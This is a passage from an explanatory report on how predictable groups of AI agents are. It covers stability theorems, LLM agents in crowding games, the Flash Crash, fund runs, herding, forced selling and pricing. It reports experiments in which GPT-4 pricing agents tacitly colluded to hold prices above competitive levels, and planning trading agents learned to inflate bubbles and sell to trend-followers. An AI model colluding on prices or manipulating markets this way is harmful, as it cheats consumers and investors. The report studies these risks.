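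The boundary that Sanders and colleagues found for unrelated payoffs has the same form as May's. Players settle when (β/α)√(e(p − 1)) is below 1, so in both cases stability depends on how strongly the parts respond to each other, multiplied by the square root of a number. But May's number, SC, is roughly how many others affect each species, so it need not grow with the size of the system. If every species interacts with about ten others, s√(SC) stays at 0.63 whether there are 100 species or a million.

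### How far the theorems apply to agents

The learning model's random payoffs are a strong assumption. If one player out of 1,000 changes its action, all 1,000 get new payoffs unrelated to the old ones. Real markets rarely work like that. When one small investor buys ten shares instead of none, almost nothing changes for anybody else.

Both models also keep each participant's influence the same as the population grows. Suppose 25 traders all affect one another with a strength of 0.2. May's formula gives 0.2 × √25 = 1, which is on the boundary of stability. But if 2,500 traders share the same market and each has a hundredth of the influence, the formula gives 0.002 × √2,500 = 0.1, so the larger market is far more stable.

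This reassuring calculation assumes that the effects largely cancel out, with some traders pushing others to buy and some pushing them to sell. If everyone pushes in the same direction, as when each sale frightens others into selling, the effects add up. The total effect on each trader is then about 5 in both the market of 25 traders (24 × 0.2) and the market of 2,500 (2,499 × 0.002), and both are unstable. In this example, whether the effects cancel matters more than the number of traders.

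Sanders and colleagues also tracked each player's choices, whereas most forecasts are about totals. If the choices of 1,000 players fluctuate chaotically but not together, much of the fluctuation may cancel out in the total, as it does when choices are independent. The total payoff did fluctuate irregularly in a three-player game, but three players are too few for much of the fluctuation to cancel out.

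Language-model agents may not learn by these rules. The players in the model know what every action would have earned and update their scores by a fixed formula. An agent that reads a text summary of past rounds might respond to one striking loss or to a sentence in its instructions, and its provider might replace the underlying language model halfway through. These differences don't make the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but they do mean that the formula for the boundary can't be used to calculate how many such agents are too many.

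### When the number of neighbours matters instead

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, dropped the assumption that every player affects every other. Their players form a network, and each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate games with its neighbours. The players learn by a similar rule, in which an exploration rate T corresponds to α/β, so a higher T means more random choices.

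They proved that such players settle on a unique fixed point if each one's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ × (number of neighbours),

where δ is the most that a change by one neighbour can alter the payoff of any action. The total number of players doesn't appear. Suppose δ is 1 and the players form a ring, each with two neighbours. Any T above 2 guarantees convergence, whether the ring has five players or five million. If 1,001 players all affect each other just as strongly, the condition requires a T above 1,000, and the dependence on total number is back.

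The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so players who fail it may still settle. It can also be far stricter than needed. When every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any exploration rate above zero is enough for play to settle, however many players there are. Opposed interests therefore don't lead to chaos by themselves. They do lead to chaos in the model by Sanders and colleagues when there are three or more players, but in that model payoffs depend on the whole combination of actions instead of separate pairs.

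For AI agents, this suggests that the total number matters less than how many others affect each agent, and how strongly. Agents that bargain with a few suppliers each are closer to the ring, so their number could grow a lot without affecting stability much. Agents that trade the same share are closer to the fully connected case, since every order moves a price that all of them face.

A high exploration rate T helps stabilize these networks, but it also means players often pass up the better action, so they can settle far from what each would choose if it responded fully to the others. Hussain and colleagues propose setting exploration rates centrally, low enough for good choices but high enough for convergence. That might suit an owner who controls a whole team, but competing principals have little reason to accept centrally set rates.

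### Language models in games of rivalry

Researchers have recently tested language models in games of this kind. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model playing each other tend to do well when they need to choose the same action and badly when they need to choose different ones.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares groups of language models with agents that flip a coin, in a version of the bar problem with four agents and room for two. Coin-flippers overcrowd the bar 31 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and 72.5 per cent for larger ones such as GPT-4. The groups also differed in other ways, including the personalities in their prompts, so model size may not explain the whole gap. Personality mattered in a game with three agents and room for one, where groups of optimists overcrowded the bar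 in 89 per cent of rounds and groups of cautious agents in 25 per cent.

A group can look more successful on average. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents move around and talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity, and the agents behaved more like people than like ideal players.

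Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play the minority game with m = 3. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the others, although this estimate is very uncertain. When six of the 11 ran on Pro, they scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents because they tended to crowd onto the same side. The study was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each combination.

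When all 11 agents ran on Pro, the variance of the outcome was 2.59 times that of coin-flippers. In the standard minority game, 11 players with m = 3 are well below the critical size of about 24, so players with random strategies would produce smaller swings than coin-flippers. The crowding among the Pro agents must therefore come from their similarity rather than their number. But adding agents would make the effect of that similarity worse. If both sides are equally likely overall, the ratio of the agents' variance to that of coin-flippers is 1 + (N − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between two agents' choices. Chong and colleagues measured an r of 0.16, which gives a ratio of 2.6 for 11 agents. If r stayed the same as the group grew, which nobody has tested, the ratio would be 17 for 101 agents and 161 for 1,001.

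Large swings can be easy to predict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every day. The journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. When agents knew only their own past journeys, 99 per cent of them changed roads every morning, so nearly the whole crowd moved back and forth. The average journey took 96 minutes, but anyone who saw one day's traffic could forecast the next day's.

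A daily message naming the less crowded road cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers might see the message and switch. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent could have saved more than an hour by switching alone, but the jam lasted for all 100 rounds, so the outcome was again bad for drivers and almost perfectly predictable.

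Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes, about what coin-flipping would give. Some people consistently followed the message and others consistently avoided the recommended road, so their habits roughly balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to exploit the agents' predictability by taking the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

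Forecasting these results before the experiment would have been much harder. The same GPT model didn't get stuck with its reasoning turned on, and neither did Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the warning pushed all of them in the same direction. GPT-6 Luna at its default setting got stuck even without the warning.

The same three researchers found equally regular crowding in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In each group, 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna had one job each to run on either of two servers. The larger server could take six jobs per round and the smaller one could take two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents tried the larger server, the ten it rejected switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting switched back. Without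 the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

In a later test with two other models, the researchers included a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the agents in a group had different numbers instead of the same one, their requests spread across the servers and they completed more jobs. Agents made the same choice at the same time less often, but each server's overall share of choices barely changed, so tests of single agents would have revealed almost no difference between the two arrangements.

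Few of these experiments varied the number of agents. Group size made hardly any difference in the road game with the warning, where groups of 20 agents averaged 96 minutes and groups of 50 averaged 95. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used much smaller language models that competed for a limited resource in groups of 7, 11 and 15. Groups whose members differed and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than coin-flippers when there was room for less than about half of the members, and less often when there was room for more. This reversal happened at about the same ratio of capacity to agents in all three group sizes. At least in groups this small, a forecaster would therefore have needed to know the ratio more than the number of agents.

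## Crashes, runs and simultaneous selling in financial markets

Automated traders took part in market crashes long before language models existed. The best-documented case shows how programs that each follow a sensible rule can push a market down together.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greece's debts when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and selling them would protect the company if the shares it owned fell further. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.

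At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. At about 2:41 these firms began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program set its pace by total volume, which included these trades. At 9 per cent of volume, it would sell 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 were traded. If traders passed the same contracts around until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared. The futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

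At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many shares took longer to recover. As buyers withdrew, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices that differed by 60 per cent or more from those moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

The program sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, because the company did part of it by hand and used programs that took account of price and time. Testing the 9 per cent rule on a quiet day would probably have revealed no problem, because the rule becomes dangerous only when other programs respond to falling prices by trading more.

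People still disagree about what caused the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) examined the exchange's records of every account that traded the contract. It classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that they did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. On this evidence, the fast traders did not start the crash, but their usual trading made it worse. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the regulators' emphasis on the selling program, which had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had also placed such orders on many days without a crash.

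The number of traders explains little about this crash. One program and 16 fast accounts did much of the damage. They were dangerous because they traded quickly and because the program's rule responded to the accounts' trading. Investigators with a record of every order could not agree on the cause afterwards, so nobody was likely to have predicted the crash that morning.

### Runs on an investment fund

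Investors can start a run just because they expect others to leave, even when there are no trades to react to. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave this problem to two kinds of AI investor.

In their game, 50 investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay that out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W others withdraw, staying pays

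2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. With θ at 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else withdraws and 0.72 if all 29 others do. The break-even point is between 13 and 14 withdrawals.

When θ is below 0.5, withdrawing is always better, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is always better. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do, and in economic theory, two outcomes are possible: everybody withdraws or everybody stays.

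Some of the AI investors were Q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Thirty of them played 500,000 rounds. In every repetition of the training, they ended up all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above, so their collective behaviour was easy to predict. They behaved as if each expected the others to decide by tossing a coin.

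Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. θ became the probability that the fund's investments would succeed, and if they failed, investors who had stayed got nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so in theory investors' behavior should not have changed. But the Q-learners now withdrew together from sound funds too, up to a θ of about 0.85.

The cause is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a Q-learner's new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest payoff. With θ at 0.8 and nobody withdrawing, staying pays 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 3,125, but the learners play for a very long time. Once a learner prefers to withdraw, it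 stops receiving the payoffs from staying that could correct its estimate, except when it tries an action at random, which it does less and less often. A default also hits all the investors who stayed at once, so the learners tend to become cautious together.

At a θ of 0.8, the learners all settled at first on staying, the correct choice, but many groups later drifted back to withdrawing. Groups that gave more weight to recent payoffs did so sooner. A long calm period therefore doesn't mean that a group will keep staying. With smaller losses, groups stopped withdrawing at a lower θ. The threshold fell by about 20 percentage points when investors who stayed got 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged.

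The other AI investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Default risk barely affected them, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from bad experiences. They never withdrew from a fund that was clearly sound. But at intermediate values of θ, some withdrew and others stayed, even though they all had the same instructions and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to the minimum.

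Their written reasoning explains why. At a θ of 0.55, the copies worked out the break-even number almost perfectly but had no basis for guessing what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to see that staying was best for all. Others withdrew because they expected the others to be cautious, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. As θ rose, more of them expected the others to stay. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the research, concludes that such investors are less prone to runs but harder to predict.

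The outcome is harder to predict only in a limited sense. The split contradicts the theory's forecast that all will leave or all will stay, but the agents decided only once and couldn't see one another's choices. If their choices are independent, they average out, as fires do for an insurer, and a tester could estimate the share that withdraws by asking one copy a few hundred times. More agents would then make the outcome easier to forecast, at least until investors could watch withdrawals as they happened, as the ten savers with money at the same bank could. Anand and colleagues also ran the language models for only three rounds, too few to measure the spread across runs well.

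Private information made the language models reason more alike. In this version, each agent saw θ with a random error of up to 0.05 instead of the true value. Each agent's signal was then a clue to what the others had seen, and all 30 agents came to believe that the others would withdraw if their signals were below some cut-off. The theoretical cut-off is about 0.57.

The ECB summary says this leads the models to take the same action, but that holds only when θ is well away from the cut-off. At a θ of 0.55, 16 agents withdrew and 14 stayed, because their signals differed. The agents had come to share a rule, which is more useful to a forecaster than a shared action would be, because anyone who knows the rule, the state of the fund and the size of the errors in the signals can calculate roughly how many will withdraw.

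These experiments don't show much about how the number of investors affects predictability. They compared 30 active investors with one, and a single investor of either kind switched at a θ of about 0.5, as it should. The presence of other investors clearly matters, but the results don't suggest that 300 would be harder to predict than 30. The learners' runs happened because they shared a way of learning that overweighted the same bad rounds.

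### Agents that follow the crowd

Herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others, can mean that the number of traders barely affects how often the market goes the wrong way. Suppose traders act one after another, each with an independent private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two traders follow their tips and agree, everyone after them copies them. Both will be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and this alone will send the whole market the wrong way equally often, whether it has ten traders or ten million.

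The Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models herd. It repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The trader also sees earlier trades and the current price, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

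In one version of the game, the price always reflects everything that earlier trades have revealed, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other version, there is only a 15 per cent chance that the asset's value has changed from 50. Traders who get signals know that it has changed, but the program that sets the price doesn't have this information, so it moves the price too little after each trade. A run of purchases can then be better evidence than a trader's own signal, and herding can be profitable.

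The AI agents followed their signals in 61 per cent of decisions in the first version and 97 per cent in the second, compared with 46 and 51 per cent for the professionals. The agents never herded in either version, and when they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. The professionals herded in only about 5 per cent of decisions in the first version and 6 per cent in the second.

The agents avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In one session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored these trades and reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the asset was actually worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way. Herding would have been the profitable choice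 in 37 per cent of the agents' decisions in this version of the game.

A firm that trades for profit would try to correct this, as Hansen and Lee did by giving the agents guidance on how to maximise profit. In the 2025 paper they wrote that agents with this guidance remained reluctant to herd. But in results presented at a Bank of Finland conference (Hansen and Lee, 2026), the guided agents herded in 47 per cent of their decisions, and only when it was profitable. Their average profit roughly quadrupled. The reassuring result therefore applies to agents that trade badly, which few firms would want to use.

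The agents' good behaviour also depended on the signals' colours. When red was the good signal and green the bad one, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the agents traded directly against both signals. The four models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, are now old. A stronger model should be better at inferring information from earlier trades, which would lead it to herd more often when herding is profitable.

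In this case, it matters whether agents act on information that the others lack. If their "private" signals all came from the same news service, agents that followed them would still buy and sell together, though this would not be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

### Automated advice and forced selling

In Saurabh Kohli's model of investment advice, the clients of today's chatbots together amount to about two independent investors. The model also covers trading by the agents themselves, which Kohli simulated because nobody has data on it at scale. The simulated agents are fixed rules rather than language models, and each works in four steps.

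1. The agent forms a view on which of 20 shares will do well. Part of this view is common to all agents, part comes from its provider's model and part from its client's circumstances.
2. If the client consults it that day, the agent adjusts the portfolio to fit the view. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves.
3. Every day, whether or not the client asks, the agent checks the portfolio's risk. Half of the agents have a volatility target, and 30 per cent have a rule that halves the client's holdings once losses exceed 15 per cent.
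4. The agent trades at once, and the agents' combined orders move prices.

A volatility target is easy to follow and sensible for the client. If the target is 12 per cent a year and the portfolio's measured volatility doubles to 24 per cent, the agent sells half the shares. But all the agents measure volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many of them sell on the same days. Their selling makes prices more volatile, which triggers further sales.

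Kohli took the shares' underlying movements from the daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, and set the agents to trade about as often as ordinary households. In the model, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Kohli had no measurement of how much of the market agents control and tried values from 1 to 15 per cent.

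The main measure of forced selling is how far the agents alone push down the overall market over five days, in a period so bad that only 1 per cent of periods are worse. This fall was 0.62 per cent when agents held 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they held 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they held 15 per cent. Doubling the agents' share increased the fall by about 40 per cent.

#### Why growth in forced selling depends on prices

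Forced selling can feed on itself. Suppose that each fall of 1 per cent makes agents sell enough to push prices down by another κ per cent. An initial fall then grows by a factor of

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1 / (1 − κ).

A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, and a κ of 0.8 makes it five times as large. If prices moved in proportion to sales, κ would grow with the agents' share of the market. At some critical share κ would reach 1, and the selling would not stop on its own. Under the square-root law, each further sale moves the price less, so the cascade dies out. Kohli found no critical share within the range tested.

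When Kohli made prices respond in proportion to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, forced selling rose much faster, from 3.1 to 10.5 per cent as the agents' share grew from 5 to 20 per cent. The conclusion that risk grows slowly with adoption therefore depends on how prices respond to sales, which could change in a panic.

The growth also comes from the agents' share of the money, not their number. A thousand agents with $1 million each and a million agents with $1,000 each would put the same pressure on prices if they followed the same rule on the same day.

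#### Why ordinary volatility doesn't reveal it

In a simulated ten-year period, annual market volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents held 15 per cent of the market. A supervisor watching volatility would see almost no change, because the forced selling is concentrated in a few days. As with the simulated market that crashes once in 10,000 days, a supervisor can learn little about rare, extreme events from a long, normal record.

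When Kohli added agents to past crises, they made the fast crashes worse. With 10 per cent of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 fall, which was about 40 per cent for these shares, by 8.6 percentage points, and the 1998 fall by 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the low point would have been 1.5 points higher, because the agents sold early and were buying again before the decline ended.

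#### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested remedies by running the same simulated markets with and without each one.

| Remedy | Change in forced selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Views that depend more on each client's circumstances | +3 to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | 0 to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over 5 days | −24% |
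| Spreading each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| A daily cap on agents' total trading when it surges | −27 to −59% |
| Five-day trading, different settings and a cap together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and its cap was rarely needed. The cap restricted trading on 0.7 per cent of days, compared with 54 per cent for the strictest cap used alone.

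The best way to reduce forced selling depended on the type of rule the agents followed. When all the agents had a volatility target, giving them different settings cut forced selling by 65 per cent, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19 per cent. When all the agents had a loss limit, spreading trades cut it by 34 per cent, and different settings had no clear effect.

Having more providers made no difference, which is surprising given how alike the models are. The reason is that an agent's views mostly move money from one share to another. If a million agents come to dislike the same company, its share price falls, but they spend the proceeds on other shares and the market as a whole hardly moves. Similar models therefore cause crowding in particular shares, while market-wide selling comes from similar risk rules, which make agents sell everything at once.

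When a widely shared model goes wrong, it can harm the whole market. Kohli gave the agents of one provider falsely pessimistic information for five days. At its worst point, the market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider had 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when the provider had 10 per cent. When every provider received the false information, the number of providers made little difference.

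The finding that similar views don't cause market-wide selling depends on what agents can do with those views. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with only one stock, so agents that turned against it had nothing else to buy, and their shared error moved the whole market. Real language-model agents could also decide against stocks in general and move their clients into cash. Kohli's distinction between views and risk rules would then be much less clear.

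The model also represents other investors only through its price formula. They might buy when agents are selling or sell before the agents do, which could soften the falls or make them worse.

Kohli built a fragility index from the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices, and used the first half of each simulated economy to forecast forced selling in the second half. In economies not used to fit the forecast, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in forced selling. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, the similarity of their views 12 per cent and the concentration of providers none. Someone who could see the agents' combined trades could therefore forecast the risk of a severe episode moderately well, without knowing what any single agent would do.

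### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents in Kohli's model do harm by accident, but agents might also learn to cause price swings because they profit from them. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which a few informed speculators learn by trial and error, like the agents in the ECB study.

In the simpler experiments, the speculators learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which kept their joint profits high, even though they couldn't communicate. When prices contained little random noise, a kind of threat sustained this restraint. If an unusual price movement suggested that one speculator had traded too aggressively, the others responded by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of noise, the cause was closer to the hot stove effect, since a few bad experiences had put the speculators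 off aggressive trading. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

In the later experiments, the learners could plan, anticipating how a trade now would affect their opportunities later. The market also contained trend-followers, who buy because the price has been rising. For example, good news might raise a share's true value from 100 to 110. The speculators keep buying past 110, the rise attracts trend-followers, and the price reaches 120. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers, and the price falls back to 110.

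Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why speculators should find it hard to sustain a bubble together. Once the price is well above the true value, each is tempted to sell before the others do. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever stopped cooperating. When trend-following was strong, the AI speculators overcame both problems by learning rules that changed their behaviour when the price crossed certain levels. Knowledge at Wharton covered the work for a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

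More agents could make this outcome more or less likely. Additional trend-followers would give the speculators more buyers. Additional speculators might ruin the scheme, because collusion usually gets harder as the group grows and each member's share of the joint profit shrinks. A forecaster would need to know the number of each, because the total alone would be of little use. The price swing would also surprise everyone except the speculators who planned it.

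Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't act differently in a laboratory. That is a fair point about the algorithms, but the rest of the simulated market must also resemble a real one. The simulated trend-followers never adjust to being exploited. Real ones may stop after losing money, and a regulator might notice the pattern.

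Language models may behave differently again. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated asset markets, concludes that they can produce many kinds of market behaviour and that "it is hard to know if a speculative price bubble will arise". But Hansen and Lee report that Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models in similar experiments tended to price assets close to their true value. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about forecasting markets in which such agents trade.

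### How much trading is autonomous

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar AI models could take similar positions and act alike under stress, and that trading models might learn to profit from crises and act to make them more likely. The experiments on planning speculators show that the second behaviour is possible in principle. Kohli's results suggest that the first concern should also cover similar risk rules attached to the models, even when the models differ.

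Speed is a separate concern. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could either increase the risk of a crisis or help stabilise the system, depending on how its users respond to one another. In later work they conclude that common data and fast reactions make crises quicker and more severe. In Kohli's simulation, agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much forced selling as a traditional automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days.

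It is harder to say how much of this applies to markets today. According to the ECB summary, machine-learning algorithms carry out 60 to 70 per cent of trading in US and other major stock markets. But an algorithm can use machine learning to predict prices, or to split a large order into small ones, without deciding for itself what to buy. Goldstein distinguishes traditional trading algorithms, which follow their owners' instructions, from agents that find their own strategies. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of UK financial firms, published in November 2024, only 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

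Among ordinary investors, too, taking advice from AI is far more common than delegating to it. Kohli cites a survey from March 2026 in which 62 per cent of 938 US investors had used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent had used them to help with their portfolios. Advice alone can make people sell around the same time, but people who have to place their own orders don't all do so within a second, or even on the same day.

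Greater autonomy could also change who can forecast a market. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the annual Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, expects what he calls asymmetric understanding. AI agents could learn how people think and respond, while people, including central bankers, might be unable to anticipate the agents. This would be true even with a few agents, because the difficulty comes from how they reason.

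Kohli's fragility index suggests that a supervisor may be able to forecast forced selling from total trades without understanding any agent's reasoning. But calculating the index requires the total trades that agents make across all platforms, and nobody collects that figure yet.

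## Prices and bargains between buying and selling agents

In April 2011, a new copy of a biology textbook was listed on Amazon for about $23.7 million. Two sellers were each using a program that set its price based on the other seller's price, and the programs had raised both prices day after day.

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic from 1992 that had gone out of print. A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory came across the listing while trying to buy a spare copy. According to Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the site had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, used these rules:

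1. Profnath charged 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's price.
2. Bordeebook charged 127.0589 per cent of profnath's price.

The first figure comes from The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) and the second from Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. If bordeebook's price is P, then after each program has acted once it is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × P ≈ 1.268P,

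so the price rises by 26.8 per cent per round. Bordeebook's copy cost $2,198,177.95 when the laboratory found it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds from there give about $23.70 million, which is the peak price. From a starting price of $50, it would take 55 rounds to pass $23 million.

Neither rule is foolish by itself. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent attracts buyers who sort by price, and a seller with a good reputation can sometimes charge more, as CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) pointed out. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have settled on a reasonable price. Prices spiralled upward because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17 per cent to profnath's price, both prices would have drifted down.

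Neither seller wanted a price of $23 million, which no one would pay for a textbook, but the price was highly predictable. The sellers failed to foresee it because neither knew the other's rule. Anyone who wrote down both prices for a few days could have worked out the rules and calculated every later price until a person stepped in, though not when that would happen. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that someone at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with what Eisen called "the predictable" $134.97. By the following Monday, CNN found the new book listed at $976.98.

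### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Forecasting is harder when pricing programs learn instead of following a fixed rule. Most research on this uses a market that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied in *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020). Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round they set prices at the same time, and seller i's share of the potential customers is

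qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)],

where pᵢ is its price, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The price that maximises their joint profit, as a monopolist would, is $1.92.

With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about $22 per round at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price to $1.60 while the other stays at $1.92, the first earns about $41 and the second about $17. Sellers can therefore keep prices high only if something makes a price cut unattractive. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without communicating.

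Calvano and colleagues had Q-learners, the trial-and-error programs also used in the European Central Bank's experiments, set both sellers' prices. Nobody told the programs to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. They learned to respond to a price cut by charging low prices for several rounds and then returning to the high price. Other researchers dispute whether this is real coordination or a side effect of programs that stop experimenting too early. The programs also needed long and costly training, so a shop was unlikely to choose them.

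Language models do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, along with recent prices, the agent's own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was a computer. Prices again ended up above the competitive level.

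How high the agents set prices depended on a few words in the prompt that most people would consider harmless. One version repeated the goal of making a profit and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged experiments and reminded agents that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. The reminder added no new information, since agents given either prompt answered in 20 out of 20 tests that lower prices sell more.

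The wording seems to have affected prices partly by changing how much the agents focused on avoiding price wars. Agents with the first prompt wrote about avoiding them more often. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. In theory, telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should make them more willing to cut prices, but prices averaged $1.685, almost exactly as before.

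Both results have since held up with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with the first wording charged $1.79 on average. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reproduced the difference between the wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. A forecaster can therefore expect prices above the competitive level in this market, but needs to see the prompts to estimate how far above. Real prompts are private, and antitrust law gives firms a reason to keep them private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises its clients not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat disclosure as a way to coordinate with competitors.

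### More sellers and different models

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as more sellers join a market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two to five copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model, in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers. The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. This overstates the effect of extra sellers, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. The third column below gives the competitive price that the demand formula implies for each number of sellers, if its other settings stay the same.

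| Sellers | Average final price | Competitive price | Difference | Rounds until prices settled | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | +22% | 195 | $0.027 |
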